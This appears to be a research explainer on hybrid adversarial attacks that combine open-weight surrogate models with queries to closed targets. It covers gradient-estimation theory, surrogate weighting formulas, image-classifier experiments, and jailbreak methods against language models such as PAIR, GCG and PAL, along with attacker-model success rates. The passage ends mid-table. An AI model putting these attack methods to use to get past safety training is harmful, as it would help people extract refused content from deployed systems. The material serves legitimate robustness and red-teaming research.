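# Hybrid Attacks on Closed AI Models: Combining Open Surrogates with API Queries

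## What a hybrid attack is and what would show that open weights help

A hybrid attack on an AI model combines a second model, which the attacker can run and inspect freely, with repeated queries to the model under attack. The attacker prepares or ranks candidate inputs on the second model, submits some of them to the target, and uses the answers to guide the next round. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the late 2010s and have since applied it to language models.

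Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy. Others keep the weights private and offer access only through a website or a programming interface, so an attacker sees far less of these closed models. If a downloaded model can make up for part of what the attacker can't see, open weights weaken the protection of closed models too. The closed model under attack is the *target model*. The model whose weights the attacker holds and uses in place of the target is the *surrogate model*, which some papers call a proxy.

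### Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an *adversarial example* as an input that stays similar to an original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Given a photograph x, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ and is small enough to escape notice (‖δ‖ ≤ ε for a fixed limit ε). An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is usually much harder.

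A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse. In the formal definition in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker transforms a request that the model would refuse into a different prompt and submits that. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge (a person, a set of rules or another model) finds that the reply fulfils the original request. This definition has no equivalent of ε, since the new prompt may look quite unlike the old one. Text also makes the search harder in one respect, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only swap one word or word fragment for another.

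Any automated search needs a way to tell which of two failed attempts came closer. The *loss* is a number that falls as the model's output approaches the attacker's goal. For a targeted attack on a classifier, it can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the attacker wants. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with a chosen compliant opening.

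The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number in the input, and it shows which small changes would lower the loss fastest. Anyone who has the weights can compute it in a single backward pass through the model. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it. One way is to nudge each pixel value up and then down, and compare the two losses. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) puts the size of an input from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at about 270,000 numbers. One full estimate made this way would therefore take about 540,000 queries, and an attack needs many estimates. Other methods use fewer queries by nudging all the pixels at once in random directions and averaging the results, but the gradient they produce is noisier.

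Even that requires *score access*, meaning an interface that returns numerical probabilities along with its label or text. Many interfaces return less. An image service may report only the winning label, and a chatbot with *text-only access* returns only its written answer, so two refusals can look identical even if the model nearly complied in one case. Papers also differ on what a "black-box" attacker can use. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) puts attacks that read token probabilities in a separate "gray-box" class, while Xu and colleagues allow their black-box attacker to use surrogates.

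### Transfer, query-only and hybrid attacks

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds the input entirely on surrogates and then tries it on the target. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 with small open language models. Their prompts succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in only 2.1% on Claude. The method needs almost no queries, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it has no way to correct the input when the surrogate's gradient leads to one that does not fool the target.

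A *query-only attack* uses the target's own answers to guide every step, so no surrogate can mislead the search. But the attacker starts with no idea where to look and needs a query for each piece of information. Queries cost money, run into rate limits and may draw attention, so experimenters set a *query budget*, the largest number of queries the attack may use on one test case. Budgets vary widely. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) allowed 4,000 queries for each small image, while *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) allowed 90 for each harmful request.

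A *hybrid attack* uses a surrogate and repeated queries to the target. The attacker hopes to generate guesses with little effort on the surrogate and correct them using the target's responses.

### Four jobs for a surrogate

Suppose a website labels photographs of birds. An attacker wants to alter a picture of a robin so that the site labels it "wren", using changes too faint for a person to see. The site's model is closed, but the attacker has downloaded an open bird classifier to use as the surrogate.

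The surrogate can supply a starting point for the query search. The attacker alters the robin picture until the surrogate labels it "wren", then submits it to the site, which may still label it "robin". Suya, Chi and colleagues conjectured that even then the altered picture should lie nearer to the site's "wren" region than the original does, because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. The query search therefore starts from the altered picture.

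During that search, the attacker can also use the surrogate to choose a direction. Cheng and colleagues compute the surrogate's gradient and bias their random changes to the pixels towards it. How strong the bias should be depends on how well the two models' gradients agree, and the early evidence on this conflicted. Suya, Chi and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates and targets were almost perpendicular, and dropped the idea. In the same year, Cheng and colleagues reported that the method needed far fewer queries, though for untargeted attacks. In an input with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so a small measured agreement could still be better than chance.

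Filtering requires less of the surrogate. The attacker makes, say, a hundred slightly different robin images, runs them through the downloaded classifier, and sends the site only the ten that the classifier scores closest to "wren". This requires the surrogate's scores but not its gradients. Filtering helps if the surrogate ranks candidates in roughly the order the site's model would, even when the surrogate's labels are often wrong.

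Finally, the attacker can retrain the surrogate, using the pictures sent to the site and the labels it returned as training data. After a few hundred queries, the downloaded classifier may imitate the site better in the region that matters for the attack, which should improve its next starting points, directions and rankings. The attack produces this data anyway, but retraining needs enough queries to help. It is the only one of the four methods that changes the surrogate itself.

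An attack may use any of these alone or together. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) combines all four in one attack on language models, though the retraining is optional. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) works under tighter conditions, where the target returns only text and limits the rate of queries. The attacker constructs the candidates using signals about refusal from the internal activity of an unrelated open model.

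### Surrogates and attacker models

Attacks on language models often also use an *attacker model*, a language model that writes candidate prompts. It needs to write well and follow instructions, but it does not have to resemble the target or predict its answers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) classifies prompts optimised through a surrogate's gradients separately from prompts written by an adversarial language model.

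PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, counts as a query-only attack because it uses no surrogate. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker model then gets the prompt, reply and score as input for its next attempt. Any model with a public interface could write the prompts, but Chao and colleagues mostly used Mixtral, an open-weight model. Their judge, Llama Guard, also had open weights.

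The choice of attacker model affected PAIR's results. Against Vicuna, an open model, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself, and 69% with the closed GPT-3.5. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries with Mixtral and 28.6 with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that the open models did better because they lacked GPT-3.5's safety training and were easier to hold to the required format. But the comparison covers only one target and three attackers that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of open weights.

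Later work casts doubt on a general advantage for open attacker models. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested how well four models could talk nine target models into giving harmful answers to 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any target gave an answer with the highest harm score. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. The best and worst attackers both have open weights. Qwen3 failed largely because it kept revealing its plan to the target or lost track of its role.

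An attack that needs no surrogate may still use open weights. Of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues tabulate, only three combine queries to the target with a surrogate, but many of the others rely on a model to write or rewrite prompts. That model could be closed, as in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, where PAIR uses GPT-3.5 to write the prompts. But an attacker may well prefer a downloaded model that nobody can switch off or monitor. This use of open weights would remain even if surrogates added nothing.

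### The same attack with and without the surrogate

To measure what a surrogate adds, an experimenter has to run the same attack on the same target with and without the surrogate, keeping the query budget, test cases, loss, judge and any attacker model the same. The *surrogate benefit* is the number of extra successes at an equal query budget, or the number of queries saved at an equal success rate.

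Comparisons between different attacks cannot replace this. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR needs 10 queries per success on Vicuna, while GCG, the gradient method of Zou and colleagues, needs about 256,000. But PAIR rewrites whole sentences and GCG swaps individual tokens using the target's own gradient, so the gap in queries doesn't measure the effect of a surrogate.

The two forms of the benefit do not always occur together. In an invented example for the bird website, the attacker has 100 photographs and tries each one until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

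| Query budget per photograph | Successes without surrogate | Successes with surrogate | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Suppose also that the attack needs a budget of 1,600 queries per photograph to reach 50 successes without the surrogate, and 400 with it. The surrogate then saves three quarters of the queries at that level of success, but an experimenter who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it was useless. Both findings are correct. If the website blocks accounts after 500 queries, the surrogate more than doubles the number of successes. If queries cost little and nobody monitors them, it saves some time.

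Real experiments produce this pattern. In one ImageNet comparison by Suya, Chi and colleagues, the same query attack succeeded on every image whether it started from the original photograph or from the failed attempt made with the surrogate. Starting from the failed attempt reduced the average number of queries by 23%, from 18,797 to 14,430.

Papers average query counts differently, so comparing them requires care. Suya, Chi and colleagues divide all queries, including those used on failures, by the number of successes. Chao and colleagues average over successful cases only, which can make a harder target look easier. PAIR succeeded on 3% of requests to an early Claude model and 48% of requests to GPT-4, but by their count it needed fewer queries per success on Claude (13.7) than on GPT-4 (23.7). If every failure used the full 90 queries, counting failures raises the averages to roughly 2,900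 queries per success for Claude and 120 for GPT-4.

The *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, depends on how success is judged. For an image classifier, the returned label shows whether the attack worked. For a jailbreak, someone has to judge the reply, and automatic judges make many mistakes. Chao and colleagues checked six of them against the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. Llama Guard, which they chose because it rarely counted a harmless reply as a jailbreak, missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rates with those of other studies for this reason. Judging errors matter less when comparing an attack with and without the surrogate, because the same judge scores both runs, but a judge that misses half the successes can still hide a small benefit.

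## Theory: how many queries a surrogate's gradient is worth

When a surrogate supplies a direction for the query search, the number of queries it saves can be derived geometrically from the number of input dimensions (d), the number of queries the attacker spends on each estimate of the target's gradient (q), and the cosine (α) of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

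### Estimating a gradient from queries

With score access, the attacker can pick a random direction u of length 1, move the image a small distance σ along it and submit the result. The change in the loss divided by that distance, (f(x + σu) − f(x))/σ, is roughly the slope of the loss in the direction u. Multiplying u by this slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and adding up the results for q directions gives a better one. The starting value f(x) is the same for every direction, so each direction requires only one new query.

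The accuracy of the estimate can be calculated by scaling the true gradient to length 1 and describing it with d perpendicular axes. The squares of its d coordinates then add up to 1. If the axes point in random directions, each square is 1/d on average, because no axis is favored. An attacker who queries along q of the axes learns q of the coordinates, so the estimate contains, on average, q/d of the gradient's squared length. This share is also the squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves the result for perpendicular directions. For independent random directions, which overlap slightly, Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave a figure of about q/(d + q − 1). The two figures are almost equal when q is much smaller than d.

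Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that, for a smooth loss and a suitable step size, the guaranteed drop in the loss at each step is proportional to the squared cosine. With q = 50 queries per step in 3,072 dimensions, the squared cosine is about 1.6%, so each step guarantees about 1.6% of the progress that the true gradient would. Doubling q doubles the guaranteed progress per step but also the queries used, so their bound on the total number of queries does not depend on q. Simple averaging does slightly worse as q grows, because the directions overlap. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) proves that, at a fixed query budget, an attacker who uses simple averaging should make a single query per step, while a different estimator can make better use of several.

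### Adding the surrogate's gradient

The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient without contacting the target. Scaled to length 1, it is one more direction, v, and a single query along v gives the target's slope there. This captures α² of the squared length of the target's gradient. The remaining 1 − α² lies in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v, and q random directions among those capture a share q/(d − 1) of it on average. The expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is therefore

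α² + (1 − α²) · q/(d − 1).

A random direction captures 1/d, so a query along v is more useful than one along a random direction when α² is larger than 1/d. The sign of α doesn't matter, because if the surrogate's gradient points away from the target's, the query returns a negative slope and the attacker reverses the direction.

The surrogate's gradient replaces α²d random queries, which is the value of q at which q/d equals α². A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. If α is 0.2, the surrogate captures 4% of the squared length, which would take about 123 random queries. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 dimensions. At that size, a cosine of only 0.05 captures 0.25%, which is worth about 376 queries.

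These values apply to each gradient estimate, so the proportional saving depends on how many queries the attacker would use anyway. For the smaller image, 50 random directions plus the surrogate's direction are as useful as about 171 random ones. With 1,000 random directions, the surrogate adds a similar amount, but the 1,001 directions together are only as useful as about 1,083 random ones.

A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet models and found that the cosine between any two was close to 0, although the models' decision boundaries aligned well. Suya and colleagues stopped using surrogate directions after seeing the same result on smaller images.

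In high dimensions, a surrogate gradient can be nearly perpendicular to the target's gradient and still be useful. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 (1/√d) with the target's gradient. A surrogate with a cosine α of 0.05 is 19 times better aligned, and because its value depends on α², it is worth about 376 random queries. Averaging α over many images can hide this value, because positive and negative cosines cancel. If α is 0.05 on half of the images and −0.05 on the other half, the average is 0, yet the surrogate is worth 376 queries on every image. The average of α², compared with 1/d, is a more useful measure.

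This shows that surrogates need very little agreement to help and that a bad one does little harm, but not that real surrogates have cosines of that size. If the expected squared cosine never falls below some value a, and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove that after T steps the expected gap between the loss and its minimum is at most 2LR²/(a(T + 1)). L measures how sharply the loss can curve, and R measures how far from the minimum the search can get. Random directions alone give a = q/d. With the surrogate, a is at least as large even if α is 0, so the bound for a given number of steps can't get worse. The surrogate adds one query per step, which is a 2% increase when q is 50.

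### How much weight the surrogate should get

P-RGF, the 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues, tilts every random direction towards v instead of querying along v separately. Each query direction is u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·r, where r is a random direction perpendicular to v. The weight λ ranges from 0, which ignores the surrogate's direction, to 1, which uses only that direction. Ordinary random sampling corresponds to λ = 1/d.

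An attack uses only the direction of the estimate, so Cheng and colleagues choose λ to maximise the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate recovers after the best possible rescaling. That share is

F(λ) = A² / ((1 − 1/q)·B + A/q),

where A = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(d − 1) and B = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(d − 1)². At λ = 1 it equals α², and at λ = 1/d it equals the q/(d + q − 1) of random sampling. The best weight, λ*, has three cases.

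| Squared cosine α² | Best weight λ* |
|---|---|
| At most 1/(d + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| Between the two limits | (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| At least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2) | 1 |

In the first case, the surrogate's gradient is worse than a random direction, and the attacker does best to search only in other directions. In the middle range, the weight rises with α² and, as long as α² exceeds 1/d, falls as q grows, because more queries leave less for the surrogate to add. The upper limit on α² is close to 2q/d. So once the surrogate's gradient is worth about 2q queries, twice the number planned for the estimate, the attacker should skip the estimate and step along v. For an image with 270,000 dimensions and q = 50, that limit corresponds to a cosine of about 0.019.

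With a good surrogate, P-RGF does better without the random directions. Each answer mixes the slope along v with the slope along r, and the method attributes part of the first to r. This error outweighs what the random directions contribute. The 2021 estimator keeps the two slopes apart and always gains some accuracy from more directions, but they require more queries. By its formula too, v alone gives the most progress per query whenever α² exceeds 1/d, provided that α stays the same throughout the search.

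The cosine α changes during an attack. When Cheng and colleagues tracked it while attacking the classifier Inception-v3, the surrogate's gradient was useful at the beginning but became less so as the attack went on, and the best weight for that gradient fell too. A hybrid attacker can respond by measuring α and shifting towards random directions as it falls.

Measuring α takes few queries. It equals the target's slope along v divided by the length of the target's gradient, and one query gives the slope. To estimate the length, the attacker measures the slope along S new random directions, averages the squared slopes, multiplies by d and takes the square root. This works because the squared slope along a random direction is on average the gradient's squared length divided by d. Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat the measurement only every ten steps, since the length changes slowly.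 With ten directions, the typical error is about 22%, by a standard approximation. That is accurate enough to choose a weight, though ten queries are far too few to find the gradient itself.

A simpler variant leaves the random directions unchanged and takes a weighted average of their gradient estimate and v. The best weights are roughly proportional to each estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a later journal version, presents both variants, each with its own optimal coefficient.

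### What the surrogate saved on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a cap of 10,000 queries each. The attacks were untargeted, the surrogate was the classifier ResNet-152, and each gradient estimate used 50 directions. They compared P-RGF with the same search at λ = 1/d, so the difference between the two shows the surrogate's benefit. They also ran both attacks with "coarse" random directions, which change blocks of neighbouring pixels together, reducing the search to 7,500 dimensions. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

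| Target | Random directions | With surrogate | Queries saved | Coarse directions | Coarse with surrogate | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 (97.7%) | 745 (98.1%) | 43% | 910 (99.1%) | 649 (99.1%) | 29% |
| VGG-16 | 749 (99.8%) | 331 (99.6%) | 56% | 372 (100.0%) | 250 (99.8%) | 33% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) | 61% | 429 (99.7%) | 232 (99.6%) | 46% |

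The success rates are nearly equal, so almost all of the benefit is in queries saved. The saving was largest against ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, though three targets are too few to establish a pattern.

The surrogate's benefit depended heavily on the choice of weight. With λ fixed at 0.5, the surrogate saved only 15% of the queries on Inception-v3 and 5 to 6% on the other two models, and all three success rates fell. A researcher who tried only that setting could easily have concluded that surrogate gradients are hardly worth using.

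The coarse directions need no surrogate, and on VGG-16 they brought the query-only attack down to 372 queries, not far above the 331 of the original hybrid attack. Adding a surrogate to the coarse directions still helped, but by less. The theory explains why. If a share A² of the gradient's squared length lies in a subspace of m dimensions, each query there captures about A²/m, and the surrogate's gradient is worth α²m/A² queries. If half of the squared length lies in the 7,500 coarse dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is worth about 38 queries, compared with 376 in the full space of a 224 × 224 image. A surrogate therefore looks most valuable when compared with an inefficient query-only attack.

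Past queries can also partly replace a surrogate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu tested an attack that uses no surrogate and takes the previous step's gradient estimate as v. In targeted attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits, it cut the median number of queries from 777 to 484.

Three defended classifiers were harder to attack, and the surrogate increased the number of successes against them. Within the same cap, the success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4% against a defence that compresses the image, from 19.5% to 60.4% against one that transforms it at random, and only from 50.3% to 51.4% against one that removes noise. The large gain against random transformations makes sense because they obscure the small differences in loss that random-direction estimates rely on, while the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient without that noise. For these tests, Cheng and colleagues smoothed the surrogate's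 gradient, which suits it to defended models.

### When the target returns only a label

Without scores, the attacker can't read slopes from single queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. The attacker looks for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original image. Measuring that distance takes several queries, but the attacker can check whether a slightly different direction is better with just one, by testing it at the old distance. If the label has already changed there, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

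Each query then yields only the sign of the slope. The expected squared cosine from q such answers is (1/d)·(2(q − 1)/π + 1), so a sign is worth about 2/π, or 64%, of a numerical slope. The restricted interface doesn't affect the surrogate's gradient, so the gradient is worth more queries than before. In the two worked examples it would replace about 193 and 591 label-only queries, up from 123 and 376.

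To get the full benefit, the attacker has to measure the slope along v properly, which takes a few more queries. A version that uses fewer queries treats v like any other direction and records only the sign of the slope. For 32 × 32 images and q = 200, Ma and colleagues calculate that this version beats random directions when the cosine is between about 0.014 and 0.61. Above that range it does worse, because a nearly perfect direction gets no more weight than each of the 199 poor ones.

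Their ImageNet experiments partly support the theory. They measured the average size of the change needed to fool the target (smaller is better). In untargeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, the size after 5,000 queries was 20.7 without a surrogate, 16.5 with one and 7.3 with two. The formula predicts such gains because the squared cosines of several surrogates add up once the attacker removes the overlap between them. But a more accurate estimate at each step evidently does not guarantee a better final result. In targeted attacks on another model, ViT, the version that measures slopes reached 11.1 after 20,000 queries with a ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 8.3 for the attack without a surrogate. The version that uses fewer queries per estimate reached 8.0.

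### Where the theory stops

The 2021 guarantee assumes a convex, smooth loss, exact slopes and no limit on how far the search may move the input. An attack on a neural network meets none of these conditions fully. Without convexity, the result for a single step still holds, but the bound on the whole search does not. Exact slopes are also hard to obtain if an interface rounds its scores, because the attacker must then measure them over larger steps, where the loss is no longer close to a straight line. No theorem gives the size of α for a given pair of models, and Cheng, Wu and Zhu note that it is usually difficult to bound, so only experiments can show whether a particular surrogate is good enough.

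The method fails more completely on text, because an attacker who can only swap whole tokens can't move a prompt a small distance in a random direction. The surrogate still has gradients, but they describe tiny changes to its internal representation of the prompt and only weakly predict the effect of swapping a token. Attacks on language models therefore mostly use the surrogate to rank and filter candidates.

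No formula comparable to α²d exists for this job, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how a surrogate can save queries. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidates, of which 20, or 2%, would bring the target closer to the goal. Submitting them in random order takes an average of 50 queries per improvement. Now suppose the attacker submits only the 100 that the surrogate ranks highest, and 6 of these are useful. The useful share triples to 6%, so the expected number of queries per improvement falls to about 17.

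The surrogate in this example is poor by most standards. It discarded 14 of the 20 useful candidates, and 94 of its 100 recommendations failed. It still helps because it kept 30% of the useful candidates but only 10% of all candidates, and the ratio of these shares is the factor of three. A surrogate that ranks candidates at random keeps the same share of both and saves no queries.

With a budget of 25 queries, tripling the share of useful candidates roughly doubles the chance of at least one improvement, from about 40% to 79%. The model assumes that all improvements are equally large and that the share of useful candidates stays constant, but a real attack probably runs short of easy improvements as it goes on.

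Filtering also lacks the quick check that makes surrogate gradients safe to use. About a dozen queries are enough to estimate α roughly, and a single query shows when the surrogate's direction needs reversing. To check whether a filter has raised the share of candidates that improve the attack from 2% to 6%, an attacker has to submit filtered and unfiltered candidates and count the improvements. By the usual sample-size formula, that takes around 370 queries of each kind, more than many attacks on language models use on a request.

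## Experiments on image classifiers: starting from a failed transfer

The simplest use of a surrogate is to give the query search a better starting point, which the gradient theory doesn't cover. No formula predicts how much a failed transfer helps as a starting point, so Suya and colleagues measured it by running the same query attacks with and without surrogates on three sets of images.

They began with three hypotheses: that failed transfers are better starting points than the original images, that the target's answers are useful training data for the surrogates, and that the surrogates' gradients help steer the search. They dropped the third and tested the other two.

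### How the experiment worked

The attack first alters an image to fool several surrogates at once, taking 100 small steps that reduce the sum of their losses. It then uses one query to test the result on the target. If the image fools the target too, the attack moves on to the next image. Otherwise, a query attack continues from the altered image, which must still stay within the size limit ε, measured from the original.

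For the query attack, Suya and colleagues used two existing methods, NES and AutoZOOM, which need access to the target model's scores. Both estimate the gradient from random directions, but NES uses many queries per step while AutoZOOM can use as few as two. The query-only baseline for each method starts from the original image.

The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels) and ImageNet. The attacker used three surrogates with different designs against each target and aimed for an especially unlikely label. The MNIST and CIFAR10 tests used 1,000 images each and allowed 4,000 queries per image. The ImageNet test used only 100 images. The paper gives the limit for this test as 10,000 queries, but that does not fit the results, since NES succeeded on every image with an average of 18,797 queries.

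### What the starting point saved

The table shows the number of queries per successful attack, first without surrogates and then with them. The last two columns exclude images where the transfer worked on the first attempt.

| Images and query attack | Success rate | Queries, all images | Saved | Queries, failed transfers only | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 91.3% to 98.9% | 1,610 to 282 | 82% | 3,248 to 770 | 76% |
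| MNIST, NES | 77.5% to 89.2% | 3,284 to 1,000 | 70% | 8,254 to 3,376 | 59% |
| CIFAR10, AutoZOOM | 92.9% to 98.2% | 1,203 to 276 | 77% | 2,143 to 781 | 64% |
| CIFAR10, NES | 98.8% to 99.8% | 1,091 to 340 | 69% | 1,632 to 934 | 43% |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 95.4% to 98.0% | 44,354 to 30,089 | 32% | 45,166 to 31,174 | 31% |
| ImageNet, NES | 100% to 100% | 18,797 to 14,430 | 23% | 19,030 to 14,939 | 21% |

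About 63% of the MNIST images and 64% of the CIFAR10 images transferred directly, using one query each. These were mostly the easier images. On the MNIST images that failed to transfer, AutoZOOM without surrogates needed about twice as many queries per success as it did on the whole set. The failed transfers were still good starting points, and on MNIST, starting from the original image was better in at most 28 cases out of 1,000.

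If AutoZOOM alone would also have succeeded on every image that transferred, the averages imply that better starting points account for roughly 54% of the queries saved on MNIST and 42% on CIFAR10, and direct transfers account for the rest. On ImageNet, the saving with NES was much smaller, and about 90% of it came from better starting points because only 3.4% of the images transferred.

### Searching over a mixture of surrogates

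*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) keeps using the surrogates throughout the query attack, whereas Suya and colleagues stop using them once it begins. The attack gives each of 20 surrogates a weight and alters the image to minimise the weighted sum of their losses. The first query uses equal weights, so it is an ordinary transfer attack. If it fails, the attack raises one surrogate's weight slightly, lowers it slightly, makes a new image for each case and submits both. It keeps the weight whose image brings the target closer to the chosen label, then moves on to the next surrogate. The search therefore adjusts 20 numbers rather than more than 100,000 pixel values.

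In targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs, Cai and colleagues' method reached 95.9% success on the classifier VGG-19 with an average of 3.0 queries, and 99.4% on DenseNet-121 with an average of 1.8. They also tested an attack in the style of Suya and colleagues with the same 20 surrogates, and it did worse. On DenseNet-121, 75.5% of its images transferred at once. The failures were passed to Square, a strong query-only attack, with up to 500 queries each. Square succeeded on only a third of them, which brought the total to 83.8%.

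All four rival attacks in the main comparison, including the P-RGF method of Cheng and colleagues, use surrogates, but a supplementary test on smaller images includes query-only rivals. In targeted attacks on another DenseNet-121, NES succeeded on 88.5% of images with an average of 4,625 queries, and an improved version called Bandits succeeded on 85.1% with 2,724. The ensemble search succeeded on all of them with an average of 1.5 queries. The gap isn't a clean measure of the surrogate benefit, because these are different attacks and the ensemble search can't run without surrogates. But more than half of the images transferred on the first query, before any search had begun, so the choice of search method can't explain most of the gap.

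The surrogates were unusually good, however. They came from the same public library as the targets and were trained on the same task. Those for DenseNet-121 included two other DenseNets, and those for VGG-19 included two other VGG models. In a label-only test on 100 images, Cai and colleagues prepared a sequence of altered images by running the search against VGG-19, then tried them in order on six other targets. Almost every image eventually fooled five of these. The sixth was ViT-L-16, a vision transformer built quite differently from most of the surrogates, and success against it rose from 18% on the first query to only 63%.

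They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service whose labels and design they did not know. They changed the top label on 91 of 100 photographs with an average of 2.9 queries. They counted any change as a success, even to a closely related label, and did not compare the results with a query-only attack.

### When the target returns only a label

The label-only experiments of Ma and colleagues include a proper query-only baseline, Sign-OPT, which runs the same search using only random directions. One of their targets was CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions from the internet. The surrogates were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which had been trained quite differently. An attack counted as successful if it changed CLIP's label while keeping the alteration below a fixed size. After 10,000 queries, the success rate was 19.4% without a surrogate, 51.4% with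 one (ResNet-50) and 89.8% with five. The surrogates helped far more here than they had for Suya and colleagues on ImageNet, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting point separately. Their hybrid attack always uses surrogate gradients as directions, but it can start from either the best of 100 random directions or a transfer attempt. In untargeted attacks on the classifier GC ViT, the transfer start raised the success rate from 10.0% to 63.2% after 1,000 queries, but only from 95.7% to 96.7% after 10,000. On Inception-v4, the transfer start was far ahead after 1,000 queries and one percentage point behind after 10,000. A good start evidently helps most early in a search that would usually succeed anyway.

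Targeted attacks on GC ViT show the effect of relying on surrogates alone for directions. The table gives success rates at four query budgets.

| Directions used | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 1.0% | 8.5% | 30.2% | 61.2% |
| Two surrogates only | 9.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Random and two surrogates | 2.6% | 24.7% | 41.0% | 60.7% |

With surrogate directions alone, the attack leads at first but then stops improving, because it can only move in directions the surrogates provide. Combining both kinds of direction nearly triples the success rate at 5,000 queries, but the advantage is gone by 20,000.

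The choice of surrogate also mattered. In untargeted attacks on the vision transformer ViT, the average alteration after 10,000 queries was 4.6 without a surrogate and 5.2 with ResNet-50, so this surrogate made the attack slightly worse. With ConViT, which is also a kind of transformer, the average fell to 3.8.

### Surrogates that share the target's weaknesses

The hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues saved few queries when the target had undergone *adversarial training*, in which developers include adversarial examples in the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Such models are called robust. On a robust CIFAR10 classifier, the three ordinary surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's queries per success by only 3.8%, from 2,632 to 2,532, and NES's by 0.7%. These attacks were untargeted because even untargeted attacks are difficult on a robust model.

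Suya and colleagues suspected that ordinary and robust classifiers have different weaknesses. Ordinary classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that people don't notice, and an attacker can disturb those without affecting the more visible features that robust classifiers use. To test this, they replaced the surrogates with two adversarially trained ones. The share of images that transferred directly rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the saving in queries rose to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and 32.1% with NES.

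A transfer rate of 40.7% does not necessarily save more queries than a rate of 20.5%, because direct transfers save none on images where the attack fails. AutoZOOM alone failed on 36% of the images, and if each failure used all 4,000 queries, failures accounted for about 84% of the total. The robust surrogates raised AutoZOOM's success rate only from 64.3% to 68.7%, so most of those queries remained.

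Two later studies repeat the comparison on ImageNet. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested Cai and colleagues' ensemble search and a dozen other attacks on 5,000 images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained robust versions of 36 classifiers and measured how well altered images transferred between selected ordinary and robust models. The table shows their results beside the CIFAR10 transfer rates; higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

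| Study and measure | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogates | Ordinary target, robust surrogates | Robust target, ordinary surrogates | Robust target, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues: direct transfers | 63.6% | 18.4% | 10.1% | 40.7% |
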